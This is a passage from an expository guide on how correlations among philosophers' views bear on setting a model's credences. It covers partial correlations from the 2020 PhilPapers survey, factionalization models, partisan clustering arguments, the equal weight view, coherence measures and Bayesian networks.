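Theism and physicalism are an example, with naturalism as the third view. In 2020, theism and physicalism correlated at −0.52, naturalism and physicalism at 0.62, and theism and naturalism at −0.47. If all three scores have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the best straight-line prediction of a philosopher's physicalism score is 0.62 times her naturalism score, and the best such prediction of her theism score is −0.47 times her naturalism score. If naturalism were the only connection, theism and physicalism would correlate at 0.62 × −0.47, or about −0.29. The observed correlation of −0.52 is stronger by 0.23.

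That −0.23 is the covariance between the leftovers, meaning the parts of the two scores that naturalism does not predict. To turn it into a correlation, we divide by the standard deviations of the leftovers. Naturalism accounts for 0.62² = 38% of the variance in physicalism and 0.47² = 22% of the variance in theism, which leaves 0.62 and 0.78. The partial correlation is therefore:

−0.23 ÷ √(0.62 × 0.78) ≈ −0.33

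Among philosophers with the same naturalism score, then, theists still tend to reject physicalism. The variance that the two views share falls from 27% to 11%. The same calculation works for the other two pairs:

| Pair | View held fixed | r before | r after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theism and physicalism | Naturalism | −0.52 | −0.33 |
| Naturalism and physicalism | Theism | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Theism and naturalism | Physicalism | −0.47 | −0.22 |

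These figures can't establish causation, because the arithmetic is the same whichever view came first. If a scientific outlook leads people to give up both God and the soul, the −0.29 is a by-product of that outlook, and −0.33 is the better guide to any direct link. If belief in God instead leads people to reject naturalism, and therefore physicalism, the −0.29 is part of theism's effect, and removing it makes that effect look too small.

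A third possibility is that people call themselves naturalists because they have already rejected God and accepted physicalism. Comparing people with the same naturalism score would then be a mistake, because it would hide some of the negative correlation between theism and physicalism. A theist who still calls herself a naturalist must have some other reason to use the label, and physicalism is a likely one.

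The remaining −0.33 could also be too strong, because answers about naturalism are an imperfect measure of a philosopher's outlook. If a fifth of the variance in those answers were noise, holding the outlook itself fixed would give a partial correlation of about −0.25. The set of people who answered also differed between pairs of questions.

Holding a third view fixed is most useful when two views have no apparent bearing on each other. In 2020, the view that abortion is permissible correlated at −0.68 with the view that design explains why the universe suits life. Holding theism fixed lowers this to about −0.40. Much of the remaining correlation may come from differences among theists, only some of whom belong to a church that condemns abortion. For Platonism and moral realism, holding heavyweight realism fixed lowers the correlation from 0.37 to about 0.27.

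Like r itself, a partial correlation can suggest which links to investigate but cannot supply conditional credences.

### Factions that form through mistrust

Views on unrelated questions can become correlated simply because people discount evidence from those who disagree with them. Weatherall and O'Connor (2018), in *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization*, showed this with a computer simulation. A group of agents faces two unrelated problems. In each, the agents choose between an old option that succeeds half the time and a new one that could be slightly better or slightly worse, like doctors comparing two pills. The new option is in fact better in both cases, but the agents start with random credences about this. Each round then has four steps:

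1. On each problem, every agent repeatedly uses the option she thinks is better. Only agents who favour the new option produce evidence about it.
2. Everyone sees everyone else's results.
3. Each agent decides how far to believe each report, depending on how close the other agent's credences are to her own on both problems.
4. She updates her credences, giving more weight to the reports she trusts.

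In the third step, an agent's credence that a reported result really occurred is 1 − d × m × (1 − p), or 0 if that is negative. Here p is the probability she gave the result beforehand, m is the strength of mistrust, and d is the distance between the two agents' credences, calculated as the square root of the sum of their squared differences.

Suppose Ann has a credence of 0.6 that the new option is better on the second problem. Ben, whose credence is 0.8, reports a result in its favour. Ann's credence in such a result was 0.75 before his report, and m is 2. If she and Ben agree exactly about the first problem, d is 0.2 and his report raises her credence in the result to 0.90. If her credence on the first problem is 0.9 and his is 0.1, d is about 0.82 and his report instead lowers her credence in the result to about 0.59.

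In the fourth step, Ann averages the credence she would have if the result occurred and the credence she would have if it did not, weighted by how strongly she believes the report. Suppose these are 0.7 and 0.3. When she and Ben agree about the first problem, his report raises her credence in the new option from 0.6 to 0.66. When they disagree, the same report lowers it to 0.54. Weatherall and O'Connor also tested agents who merely ignore reports they distrust, and these agents formed factions too.

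They ran each combination of settings 1,024 times. Groups usually agreed on the truth when mistrust was low, but split on both problems when it was higher. The two splits lined up more closely than they did when trust on each problem depended only on views about that problem. In another version, half the agents began certain of one answer to the first problem and the other half began certain of the opposite. Disagreement about the second problem then tended to follow the existing division, but chance determined which side took which view.

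The correlation was strongest at moderate levels of mistrust. At high levels, the agents split into four camps, one for each combination of views, and the correlation fell even though each camp distrusted all the others. A low correlation therefore does not rule out factions. Mistrust also made the agents less accurate, because those who wrongly favoured the old option dismissed the only agents who were testing the new one.

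Weatherall and O'Connor present this as a "how possibly" model, which shows that mistrust could produce factions but doesn't show that it produced any real ones. The result also depends on how agents measure the distance between their beliefs. If they judged one another by the question they agreed on most, adding questions would bring them closer together.

The mechanism is attractive for technical subjects because, as *Comment on "Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization"* points out, tribalism cannot explain correlated disagreement on narrow questions that don't signal group membership. Many of the survey's questions are of this kind. But philosophers mostly exchange arguments, and a reader can check an argument without trusting its author. Mistrust probably has more effect on which arguments philosophers read and whether they accept one another's intuitions.

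### Factions that form through shared evidence

Factions can also form among agents who see the same evidence and respond to it rationally. In *Rational factionalization for agents with probabilistically related beliefs*, Freeborn (2024) simulated agents who agree about how their beliefs bear on one another and differ only in their starting credences. No agent in this model discounts another's evidence.

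One of Freeborn's examples has three claims: the air pressure is low, the barometer is accurate, and the barometer reads low. All the agents agree that a low reading has a probability of 0.9 if the first two claims are both true or both false, and 0.1 otherwise. An inaccurate barometer therefore usually gives the wrong reading.

Suppose Clara and Tom each have a credence of 0.5 that the pressure is low. Clara's credence that the barometer is accurate is 0.8, and Tom's is 0.2. Assume that an accurate barometer gives the right reading with probability 0.9, and an inaccurate one with probability 0.1. For Clara, the probability of a low reading is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 if the pressure is low, and 0.26 if it is not. When the barometer reads low, her credence in low pressure rises to 0.74. Tom's two probabilities are reversed, so his credence falls to 0.26. They now disagree about the pressure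 because they differed in how much they trusted the barometer.

Freeborn gave 40 agents random starting credences and 20 pieces of evidence that a barometer read low. The agents formed two clusters, one with high credences in both low pressure and the barometer's accuracy, and one with low credences in both. Adding claims about the type of barometer and whether that type is reliable produced four clusters. In a simpler example with only low pressure and rain, evidence of rain moved all the agents in the same direction and their views converged.

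Freeborn also argues that, in general, agents of this kind should never expect new evidence to spread their views out in every direction. On average, their joint credences move closer together. If their credences in the separate claims move apart, their views must become more correlated. This happens only while the evidence leaves some questions open, since enough evidence on every claim would bring the agents together.

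In philosophy, a method might play the role of the barometer. For example, whether someone counts the conceivability of zombies against physicalism depends on whether they trust the method of treating whatever is conceivable as probably possible.

A survey could find the same r in a population of either kind, but the individual agents differ. Weatherall and O'Connor's agents treat the two problems as unrelated, so learning the answer to one would not change their view of the other. Clara does link her beliefs. After the low reading, her credence that the pressure is low and the barometer is accurate is 0.72, but it would be 0.74 × 0.8 = 0.59 if she treated the two as independent. Tom links them too, and he and Clara agree about what would follow if the barometer were accurate. So a better survey might ask both theists and atheists how likely physicalism would be if God existed, and how likely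 if not. Similar answers from both groups would be evidence of a link that comes from reasons.

One objection to explaining real factions this way is that ideological sorting often changes people's beliefs in predictable ways, as *Polarization is not Standard Bayesian* points out. A standard Bayesian's present credence must equal the average of the credences she expects to have later. Clara meets this condition. Before looking, she thinks a low reading and a high one equally likely, and they would leave her at 0.74 or 0.26, which average 0.5, so she cannot predict which way she will move. Dorst, in *Rational Polarization*, argues that standard Bayesian assumptions make predictable polarisation irrational whatever people's background beliefs or patterns of trust, and concludes that we should drop those assumptions. If a student can foresee that a particular department will turn her into a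 physicalist and a consequentialist, Freeborn's model does not explain the change.

### Personality, politics and life experience

William James thought that temperament held packages together, and there is some direct evidence on this. The psychologist David Yaden and the philosopher Derek Anderson gave 314 philosophers, 264 of them professors, questions from the PhilPapers survey along with measures of personality, well-being and life experience. According to Daily Nous' *What Predicts Professional Philosophers' Views?*, particular views were not predicted by age, gender, income, ethnicity or the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). The summary also lists links between theism and agreeableness and between conscientiousness and believing that zombies are possible, so it is not entirely consistent. But the anti-naturalist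 package, which includes theism, non-physicalism and libertarian free will, was largely unrelated to personality or well-being.

Other characteristics did predict some views. Philosophers who deny free will because they accept determinism reported lower life satisfaction and more depression and anxiety. Those more interested in numbers were more likely to accept physicalism and consequentialism. Theists and idealists were more likely to have had a transformative or self-transcendent experience, and people who had used psychedelics or marijuana were more likely to reject realism about morality and beauty. Right-leaning philosophers were more likely to accept theism, libertarian free will and non-physicalism, so politics predicts the anti-naturalist package better than personality does.

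The negative results are weaker evidence than they look, because Yaden and Anderson had only 314 respondents and used a strict significance level of 0.001 to avoid false positives. Under those conditions, a correlation has to reach about 0.18 to be significant. The much larger 2020 survey found correlations of 0.13 to 0.15 between gender and several views that both studies covered, including idealism and the view that one should not switch the trolley. Yaden and Anderson would probably have missed effects of that size.

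Small effects cannot explain strongly correlated packages, however. A trait that correlates at 0.3 with each of two views adds only 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 to the correlation between them. A single trait would have to correlate at about 0.72 with both theism and physicalism to produce a correlation as strong as the one between them. No personality trait in the study comes close to that.

The direction of influence is also uncertain. A commenter on Daily Nous suggests that believing there is no free will might make people unhappy, and that theists may be readier to describe an unusual experience as transcendent. Yaden and Anderson suggest that a psychological state could also be evidence for a belief, or seem to be. For example, some features of depression might seem to show a lack of free will. If so, the same correlation could be classed under temperament or evidence, depending on whether the experience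 supports the belief or merely causes it.

### Philosophers of religion

Specialists differ most from other philosophers in the philosophy of religion. Leaving aside "other" answers, 78% of specialists in the 2020 survey were theists, compared with 17% of other philosophers. The gap was about as large for belief in cosmic design, at 74% to 13%. Either the arguments persuade people who study them closely, or people who already believe in God choose to study them.

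Most of the evidence comes from surveys by the philosopher Helen De Cruz, and it favours selection. Skeptic Ink reports an argument from her data that theists outnumbered atheists and agnostics by a larger ratio before exposure to the philosophy of religion than after it. Studying the field therefore cannot explain why so many of its specialists are theists. De Cruz told Sosis (2018), in an interview for *What It Is Like to Be a Philosopher*, that her research suggests the field might be a form of "faith seeking understanding", although she thought outsiders exaggerate how much of it is a defence of religion.

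The drop in the ratio is not good evidence that the arguments favour atheism, either. If 80 of 100 new specialists are theists and a tenth of each group change sides, eight people leave theism and only two adopt it. The share of theists falls even though both groups are equally likely to change sides.

Study may still affect how philosophers judge particular arguments. De Cruz asked philosophers to rate arguments about God's existence from very strong to very weak. According to First Things' *Arguments for Believers* (2012), she first thought the results mainly showed confirmation bias, with theists and atheists each favouring their own side, but a closer analysis of the individual arguments persuaded her that specialism also made a difference. In a later study, *Religious beliefs and philosophical views* (2018), De Cruz drew on written answers from philosophers of religion and concluded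 that factors such as upbringing and education definitely influence their philosophical views.

Selection into philosophy of religion explains why its specialists differ from other philosophers, but it explains little of the correlation between theism and physicalism across the profession. In 2020, specialising in the field correlated at 0.40 with theism and −0.23 with physicalism. Controlling for that specialism only weakens the correlation between theism and physicalism from −0.52 to −0.48.

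## Judging whether clustering counts for or against a set of views

A developer who has worked out why two views correlate still has to decide how much credence a model should give them, and the correlation might itself be evidence for or against them. A party line looks suspicious when it covers unrelated questions. But views that fit together seem to support one another, and an opponent who is wrong about many related questions seems easier to dismiss. How much weight these considerations deserve depends largely on whether people's mistakes have a common source.

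### Why a party line looks suspicious

Joshi's *What Are the Chances You're Right About Everything?* starts from nine American political claims on subjects such as abortion, carbon taxes, gun control and the minimum wage. Joshi calls them orthogonal, meaning that a position on one doesn't commit anyone to a position on another. Yet in data that Simon Cullen collected from 406 online participants, people's answers were correlated. Support for a higher minimum wage, for example, correlated at 0.441 with the belief that police unfairly target African Americans. A single principal component accounted for 44.2% of the variance, which is what we would see if every pair of answers correlated at about 0.37. The equivalent correlation for philosophers in the 2020 PhilPapers survey is about 0.11.

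Suppose one side is right about all nine claims and the other side disagrees about all nine. The other side is then wrong every time, and ignorance alone can't explain that. If members of the public guessed their way through a physics quiz with two options per question, they would get about half the answers right and their mistakes would be scattered, so the physicists would form the only cluster. Someone guessing on nine questions would have a 1 in 512 chance of getting them all wrong. Joshi concludes that a partisan has to regard the other side as anti-reliable, meaning drawn towards wrong answers rather than merely bad at finding right ones.

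A single mistake can make someone anti-reliable about one subject. An engineer who puts the moon's gravity at 2.62 m/s² instead of 1.62 will get many landing calculations wrong. But Joshi doubts that any realistic way of forming beliefs could make someone anti-reliable across unrelated subjects. He thinks it more likely that each side is right about some questions, and that both owe their views to irrelevant influences or one-sided evidence. Anyone who confidently holds a whole party line should therefore become less confident, especially if it covers many unrelated questions. *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Ignore Unwelcome Epistemic Company* supports Joshi's premise, arguing that unreliable people are common but anti-reliable ones are extremely rare.

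Joshi looks for traits that could make one side anti-reliable after all. He rules out low intelligence because it should produce scattered mistakes. His best candidate comes from the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who found that liberals respond mainly to harm and unfairness, while conservatives also respond strongly to loyalty, authority and sanctity. A liberal could say that these extra responses distort moral judgment, and a conservative could say that liberals miss real values. Either could be right, but each would first have to show that their own side's responses are the better guide to moral truth.

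### Replies to the argument

Hedden points out in *The Rational Partisan* that liberals and conservatives agree about a great deal. Both think that slavery should be illegal and that drivers should need licences. The main parties don't dispute these views, so few people think of them as political. A conservative who believes she is right about everything can therefore regard liberals as good judges overall who are wrong on the questions still in dispute. That weakens the charge of anti-reliability, but it doesn't explain why the liberals' mistakes would be correlated.

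Hedden explains this with a model in which some people think for themselves and others copy. Each independent thinker has the same chance of answering any question correctly, say 0.6, and every answer is independent of the rest. A few of these thinkers, picked at random, are opinion leaders, and each follower adopts all of one leader's answers. With ten questions, an independent thinker gets all of them right with probability 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.006. Any particular set of answers containing a mistake is less likely. For example, the probability of being wrong only on question seven is about 0.004. In a large enough population, the independent thinkers therefore cluster around the truth, and the other clusters consist of leaders and their followers.

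If someone at the centre of one of two clusters can't tell which contains the independent thinkers, her credence that she is right about all ten questions should rise from 0.006 to about 0.5. Her credence in each answer that the clusters share rises almost to 1, while her credence in each disputed answer falls from 0.6 to about 0.5. These changes are compatible because she now expects her disputed answers to be either all right or all wrong. If the clusters dispute four questions, for example, her credence that she is right about all four rises from 0.13 to about 0.5.

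In this model, someone who learns how opinions cluster can no longer treat unrelated claims as independent, because their confidence in each claim depends on how reliable they think the same people are. A developer who linked claims only when one bears on another would miss this dependence. The model also shows that Hedden and Joshi are closer than their conclusions suggest, since both would have partisans become less sure of each disputed answer unless they have further evidence. Hedden thinks they often do, because arguments such as those about the minimum wage still count as evidence.

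But the cluster around the truth may be too small to notice. If all 1,785 respondents to the 2020 survey were independent thinkers with a 0.6 chance of being right on each question, about 11 would answer a given set of ten questions perfectly, and about seven would give each of the ten possible sets of answers with one mistake. With 30 questions, the expected number of perfect respondents would be 0.0004. Hedden accepts that the true cluster needn't be large or prominent. Under these assumptions, though, if a long package of views were common enough to be well known, its holders would almost certainly be following others.

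In *Interthematic Polarization*, Dellsén offers two other replies. First, people can reason well and still be wrong about many things if they rely on misleading evidence, such as a bad news source that covers both climate change and vaccines. Second, a partisan can side with her group on every question without believing it is right about all of them. If she thinks it is right on 60% of disputed questions, and its mistakes are independent, she can agree with it on each of nine questions while having a credence of only about 0.01 that it is right on all nine. *How Partisanship Can Moderate the Influence of Communicated Information* (2024) similarly traces trust in fellow partisans to the inference that they are more likely to be right.

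These replies show how the other side could be wrong without being strange, but they don't show that the other side has the misleading evidence rather than one's own. Joshi names different sources of information as a likely cause of the clusters, and recommends seeking out the evidence that opponents have. In *Zetetic Intransigence and Democratic Participation*, Joshi (2024) gives an example that suggests how hard the problem is to detect in oneself. Two medieval doctors are looking for a cure for the plague. Both are less reliable than chance, yet each can be justified in thinking that they are both more reliable than chance. A respected but false theory of disease could put them in that position, so anti-reliability may be less unusual than Joshi assumed in his original argument.

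### How far the argument applies to philosophy

Joshi's argument applies only when the questions are unrelated. He grants that clustering would raise no special problem if every position in the cluster rested on one principle, and he exempts libertarians and Marxists because their views might plausibly follow from a core principle. If the positions rested on five separate principles, he would ask why the other side got all five wrong.

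Many of the strongest correlations among philosophers fall under this exemption. If atheists are right, a theist who rejects physicalism and naturalism may have made one mistake about God that led to the others, much as the engineer's error about gravity spoiled all her calculations. This explanation doesn't require theists to be drawn to falsehood in general. The argument has more force against a philosopher whose views on capitalism and the biology of race go together for no reason she can give. But philosophers' answers correlate much less strongly than those of Cullen's participants, and few philosophers hold every view in a long package, so not many are in the position Joshi describes.

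A shared principle only partly protects a set of views from the suspicion that clustering raises. Joshi notes that someone who prioritizes helping the worst off could still oppose a minimum wage, because economists disagree about whether it helps the poor. Similarly, naturalism leads to physicalism only with the further claim that a scientific account of consciousness would be a physical one. If naturalists also agreed on a dozen claims that naturalism doesn't settle, Joshi could ask why their opponents should be wrong about all of them.

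However, positions that are exempt because they rest on one principle are likely to be wrong together if that principle is false. A model that gives such a package a high credence should therefore give a substantial share of its remaining credence to the possibility that most of the package is wrong.

### Opponents who are wrong about allied questions

Disagreement might count against a view even if clustering doesn't. Conciliation means moving towards the opinion of someone who disagrees, and in 2007 the philosopher Adam Elga defended a demanding version of it, the equal weight view. On Elga's definition, a person counts someone as a peer on a question if she thinks, without relying on her own reasoning about the question, that each of them would be equally likely to be mistaken if they disagreed. If a peer then disagrees with her, her credence that she is right should be 0.5. Otherwise,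 two friends who kept disagreeing about which horse had won a race could each conclude, from the disagreements alone, that the other was a bad judge. The view remains contested. In *More Hope for Conciliationism*, Justin (2025) defends conciliation against critics who already consider it defeated.

The equal weight view seems to require people to suspend judgment on almost every controversial question. Elga answers that it doesn't, because views come in clusters. Ann and Beth disagree about abortion, but also about whether humans have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some terminally ill infants, and how important rights are in ethics. When Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion, she still thinks Beth is wrong about these related questions. She therefore doesn't count Beth as a peer on abortion and doesn't have to give Beth's opinion the same weight as her own. The people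 Ann does count as peers will mostly agree with her already.

Some invented numbers show how much difference this makes. Suppose Ann begins by thinking that she and Beth are each equally likely to be a good judge, who is right 80% of the time, or a poor one, who is right half the time. Each then has a 65% chance of being right about abortion, and if they disagree, Ann's credence in her own answer should be 0.5. Now Ann marks them both on the three allied questions, using her own answers as the key. She gets three out of three and Beth gets none. Ann's estimate of her own reliability rises to 0.741 and her estimate of Beth's falls to 0.518. If their errors are independent, her credence that she is right about abortion becomes:

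(0.741 × 0.482) ÷ (0.741 × 0.482 + 0.259 × 0.518) ≈ 0.73

If Beth had agreed with her on the allied questions, Ann would have rated them equally and stayed at 0.5.

An obvious objection is that this reasoning is circular, since Beth can mark the same three questions with her own answers and reach 0.73 for the opposite view of abortion. Elga considers the objection that Ann can't use her own answers to judge Beth, because Beth disputes those too, and that Ann should set aside the whole cluster as one large disagreement. He replies that setting aside so much would leave Ann with no definite opinion of Beth's reliability. Beth may be good at mathematics or film criticism, but Ann can only use her own outlook to judge whether those talents carry over to ethics. Ann therefore has no reason to count Beth as a peer about the cluster, and the equal weight view doesn't determine how she should respond.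 Elga accepts that if they disagreed only about abortion and a few closely linked questions, Ann might well have to give Beth's opinion significant weight.

Vavova develops this reply in *Moral Disagreement and Moral Skepticism* (2014). The deeper a disagreement goes, the more beliefs each person has to set aside, and the less she has left to judge the other by. Nathan King objects that a person who can't tell who is more reliable should lose confidence for that reason. Vavova thinks this asks too much. If people had to revise their beliefs whenever they lacked independent grounds for thinking themselves more reliable, they would have to give up everything when someone disagreed with them about everything, because no independent grounds would remain. Vavova would require revision only when there are good independent grounds for thinking that the other person is at least as reliable.

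This defence permits less than Elga's original argument did. Under it, Ann can keep whatever credence the arguments about abortion justify, but Beth's membership in the other camp doesn't entitle Ann to raise that credence to 0.73. The defence also doesn't answer Joshi's point that a partisan who denies that any particular opponent is her peer still has to explain why opinion forms two clusters.

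Clustering weakens Ann's calculation in another way. If Beth's answers to all three allied questions follow from her belief in souls, one mistake could have produced them all, and Ann should count it against her only once. Ann's credence in her own view on abortion would then be about 0.61 instead of 0.73. The more tightly views cluster, the less one can infer about an opponent's judgment from each further disagreement.

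A language model that gave philosophers' views less weight because they disagreed with it on related questions would tend to reinforce whichever package it started with, much as mistrust does in Weatherall and O'Connor's simulations. Dellsén argues that a form of this distrust is rational for an individual, because someone who reasoned poorly or had misleading evidence on one topic is more likely to have the same problem on another. But Dellsén also thinks the resulting breakdown in communication is bad for the community. That objection applies more strongly to a model that millions of people consult than to one philosopher.

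### Whether coherence makes a package more probable

Coherentists hold that beliefs can gain support from fitting together, as the stories of several witnesses might. To test this idea, philosophers have proposed ways of measuring coherence. One of the simplest, from Tomoji Shogenji, divides the probability that all the claims are true by what it would be if they were independent. For two claims, the ratio is:

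P(A and B) ÷ (P(A) × P(B))

A ratio above 1 means each claim makes the other more probable, 1 means they are independent, and 0 means they can't both be true. In the invented uploading example, the model's credence that both the upload would be conscious and continuity is enough for survival was 0.40. It would have been 0.30 if the claims were independent, so the ratio is about 1.33.

A conjunction is never more probable than its least probable claim, however high the ratio, because it is true only if all its claims are. Adding a claim to a package can raise its coherence but never its probability. If two claims each have a probability of 0.01 and entail each other, their ratio is 100, but the probability that both are true is 0.01. If two independent claims each have a probability of 0.9, their ratio is 1, but the probability that both are true is 0.81.

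A fairer test takes packages that start with the same probability of being entirely true and compares their probabilities after a separate source has affirmed each claim. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann (2003) proved that even in this test, no measure of coherence guarantees that the more coherent package is more probable. They assumed conditions that should favour coherence. The sources are equally reliable, and each is more likely to affirm its claim if the claim is true than if it is false. The sources are also independent, meaning that what each one reports depends only on whether its own claim is true.

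Two invented packages of three claims each show why the guarantee fails. The table gives the probability, before anyone has reported, that a given number of the claims are false.

| False claims | Package A | Package B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| One | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Two | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Three | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Let x be the probability that a source affirms a false claim, divided by the probability that it affirms a true one. Each false claim in a package makes three favourable reports less likely by a factor of x. After three such reports, the probability that all of package A is true is:

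0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.3x + 0.1x² + 0.5x³)

The formula for package B is the same, with its own column of numbers. If the sources are poor and x is 0.5, package A has a probability of 0.30 and package B 0.28. If the sources are good and x is 0.1, A has 0.76 and B 0.79. B becomes more probable than A when x falls below 0.25. If the three claims within each package are equally probable, Shogenji's ratio is 2.7 for A and 1.2 for B, so it ranks A higher, which is right with poor sources and wrong with good ones. No measure based only on the claims can be right in both cases, because the correct ranking depends on how reliable the sources are.

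Erik Olsson (2005) proved a similar result for a still simpler case, in which two independent witnesses affirm the same claim and each is either perfectly reliable or guessing. Suppose each has an even chance of being reliable, and a guesser affirms the claim with a probability equal to the claim's initial probability. Their agreement then raises the claim's probability from 0.01 to 0.99, from 0.5 to 0.90, or from 0.9 to 0.98, depending on where it started. The least likely claim ends up highest because guessers would rarely both affirm it, so the agreement is strong evidence that the witnesses are reliable. The starting probability that gives the lowest result depends on how likely the witnesses are to be reliable, so again no measure of coherence gets the order right in every case.

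Agreement adds nothing if the sources are worthless. When x is 1, the probability of package A stays at 0.1 however many reports come in. Agreement also adds little if one source has influenced the others, as is usual in philosophy. One philosopher judged all the positions in her package, so they aren't independent reports, and she probably adjusted some of them to fit the rest. Her views would then be coherent whether or not they were true.

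Coherence still lets evidence for one claim support another. For example, if the model learns that the upload would be conscious, it becomes more confident that continuity is enough. Until it gets such evidence, linking the two claims raises its credence that both are true, but not its credence in either one.

### How many independent opinions a survey contains

Shared influence also limits what a model can learn from the number of philosophers who hold a view. Let ρ be the average correlation between two respondents' errors on a question. This differs from r, which compares answers to two questions. If n respondents are equally accurate on average, their opinions together carry the weight of this many independent ones:

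n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The formula comes from the variance of the respondents' average error. If their errors are independent, this is one respondent's error variance divided by n. Correlation multiplies it by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, because errors that point the same way don't cancel. Dividing n by the same factor gives the number of independent respondents whose average would be equally precise.

If ρ is 0.1, the 1,785 respondents to the 2020 survey provide about as much evidence as ten independent respondents would, and if it is 0.01, about as much as 95 would. Nobody can measure ρ directly for most philosophical questions, because that would require knowing the right answers, so 0.1 is only an illustration. But most respondents were analytic philosophers, and many will have read the same books and papers, so it would be surprising if their errors were independent.

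The difference matters most for narrow majorities. Suppose each philosopher has a 60% chance of being right on a yes-or-no question. With 1,785 independent respondents, the majority would almost certainly be right. With ten, it would be right only about 73% of the time, if a coin toss settles ties. Hedden's cluster around the truth also depends on independence. If the people who think for themselves all learned from the same few teachers, they could cluster around a shared mistake instead. If followers copy a leader exactly, ρ is 1 and the whole cluster counts as one opinion.

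Surveying more people of the same kind hardly helps. With ρ at 0.1, another 1,000 respondents would raise the effective number from 9.95 to 9.97, and it could never exceed ten. Ten philosophers from a tradition whose errors were unrelated to those of the first group would add about five, even if their errors correlated with each other at 0.1. This assumes that the analysis weights the two groups by their effective numbers. The same reasoning applies to asking several AI models trained on much the same text. A developer using expert opinion to set a model's credences would therefore gain more from a few philosophers trained in a different tradition than from a much larger survey of English-speaking departments.

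## Writing down joint credences for several positions

Once a developer has decided which positions to link, they have to express the links as numbers. Two claims need only one number beyond their separate credences, but five can need 26. A developer who takes those numbers from different sources can easily end up with an inconsistent set.

### Two claims

Suppose a model has a credence of 0.20 in theism and 0.55 in physicalism about the mind. These numbers are illustrative, though they are close to the shares of philosophers who accepted or leaned towards each view in 2020. If the claims were independent, the joint credence in both would be 0.20 × 0.55 = 0.11. Rearranging the definition of r for yes-or-no claims shows how a correlation changes this:

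P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B) + r × √(P(A) × (1 − P(A)) × P(B) × (1 − P(B)))

Here the square root is √(0.20 × 0.80 × 0.55 × 0.45), or about 0.199. With a correlation of −0.5, the joint credence is 0.11 − 0.0995, or about 0.01. Subtraction gives the other three cells, because each row and column must add up to a credence that the model already has:

| | Physicalism true | Physicalism false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
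| **God exists** | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| **God does not exist** | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.80 |
| **Total** | 0.55 | 0.45 | 1.00 |

No cell can be negative, so the correlation can't go below −0.11 ÷ 0.199, or about −0.55. The joint credence also can't exceed the smaller of the two separate credences, 0.20, which limits the correlation to at most about 0.45. Huber and Marić (2017), in *Bernoulli Correlations and Cut Polytopes*, note that these limits, called the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds, determine exactly which correlations are possible between two variables. With these credences, a seemingly moderate correlation of −0.5 is nine-tenths of the way from treating theism and physicalism as independent to treating them as incompatible.

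The bounds on the correlation depend on the separate credences. If the model's credence in theism were 0.05, the lowest possible correlation would be about −0.25. Putting a correlation of −0.5 into the formula would then give a joint credence of −0.03, which is impossible because a credence can't be negative.

Conditional credences are easier to judge than r, since few people have an opinion about whether r should be −0.5 or −0.3. According to the table, the credence in physicalism is 0.01 ÷ 0.20 = 0.05 if God exists and 0.54 ÷ 0.80 = 0.675 if not. A philosopher thinking of Christian materialists such as van Inwagen could argue that 0.05 is too low.

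### Changing one credence

Now suppose that discoveries about the brain raise the model's credence in physicalism from 0.55 to 0.80. In the table, the credence in theism is 0.01 ÷ 0.55, or about 0.02, if physicalism is true and 0.19 ÷ 0.45, or about 0.42, if it is false. If those two conditional credences stay fixed, the new credence in theism is their average, weighted by the new credences in physicalism and its negation:

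0.80 × 0.018 + 0.20 × 0.422 ≈ 0.10

The credence in theism has halved. It would have stayed at 0.20 if the model treated the claims as independent.

This rule is called Jeffrey conditioning, after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. It is appropriate when the new evidence bears on God's existence only through what it shows about the mind, as a discovery about the brain plausibly does. A well-documented miracle might lower the model's credence in physicalism, but it would also be direct evidence for God, so the conditional credences would have to change too.

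This update changes the correlation r from −0.50 to about −0.54, although the model's credences in theism given physicalism and given its falsity stay the same. A developer should therefore store the conditional credences and calculate r from them when needed.

### Why a survey correlation does not fit the formula

The formula is for claims that are either true or false. The 2020 survey's correlation of −0.52 between theism and physicalism can't go straight into it, because the survey's scores, which run from −2 to 2, also reflect how firmly people hold their views.

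An extreme case shows how much this can matter. Suppose 100 philosophers answer two questions, with 25 giving each combination of yes and no. The yes-or-no correlation is 0, because knowing someone's answer to one question doesn't help you guess their answer to the other. Now suppose that those who give the same answer to both questions are certain (2 and 2, or −2 and −2), while those who give different answers only lean (1 and −1, or −1 and 1). The average product of the two scores is (4 + 4 − 1 − 1) ÷ 4 = 1.5, and the variance of each is (4 + 4 + 1 + 1) ÷ 4 = 2.5. The correlation between the scores is 1.5 ÷ 2.5 = 0.6.

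Real answers are unlikely to be so neat, but people who hold an unusual combination of views may well be less sure of them. Neutral answers are also a problem, because they affect the survey's correlations but have no row in a table of what might be true.

A developer who has the individual responses can skip the formula and count what share of theists and what share of atheists accept physicalism. Those shares have the same form as the conditional credences the model needs, but they are facts about a population, so the developer also needs a reason to think the model should adopt them.

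### Four or five claims

Each extra claim doubles the number of combinations, so four claims have 16 and ten have 1,024. Since the credences must add up to 1, the last one follows from the others, which leaves 15 to choose for four claims and 1,023 for ten. Few people have a considered opinion about most of them, such as the credence that God exists, physicalism is true, uploads are conscious and psychological continuity is not enough for survival.

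A Bayesian network reduces the work. It is a belief network in which arrows connect some of the claims, and each claim has a credence for every combination of truth and falsity among the claims whose arrows point to it. The arrows must not form a loop. This invented network adds theism and physicalism to the uploading example:

| Claim | Arrow from | Credence |
|---|---|---|
| God exists | none | 0.20 |
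| Physicalism is true | God exists | 0.05 if God exists, 0.675 if not |
| An upload would be conscious | Physicalism is true | 0.78 if physicalism is true, 0.38 if not |
| Continuity is enough for survival | An upload would be conscious | 0.67 if conscious, 0.25 if not |

These seven numbers determine the credences in all 16 combinations. To find one, we multiply one number from each row. For example, the credence that there is no God, physicalism is true, uploads are conscious and continuity is enough is 0.80 × 0.675 × 0.78 × 0.67, or about 0.28. The network also reproduces the earlier credences of 0.60 that an upload would be conscious and 0.40 that the user would survive.

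If the model learned that God exists, its credence in physicalism would fall to 0.05. Its credence that an upload would be conscious would then be 0.05 × 0.78 + 0.95 × 0.38 = 0.40, and its credence in the user's survival would fall from 0.40 to about 0.27.

### What an arrow means

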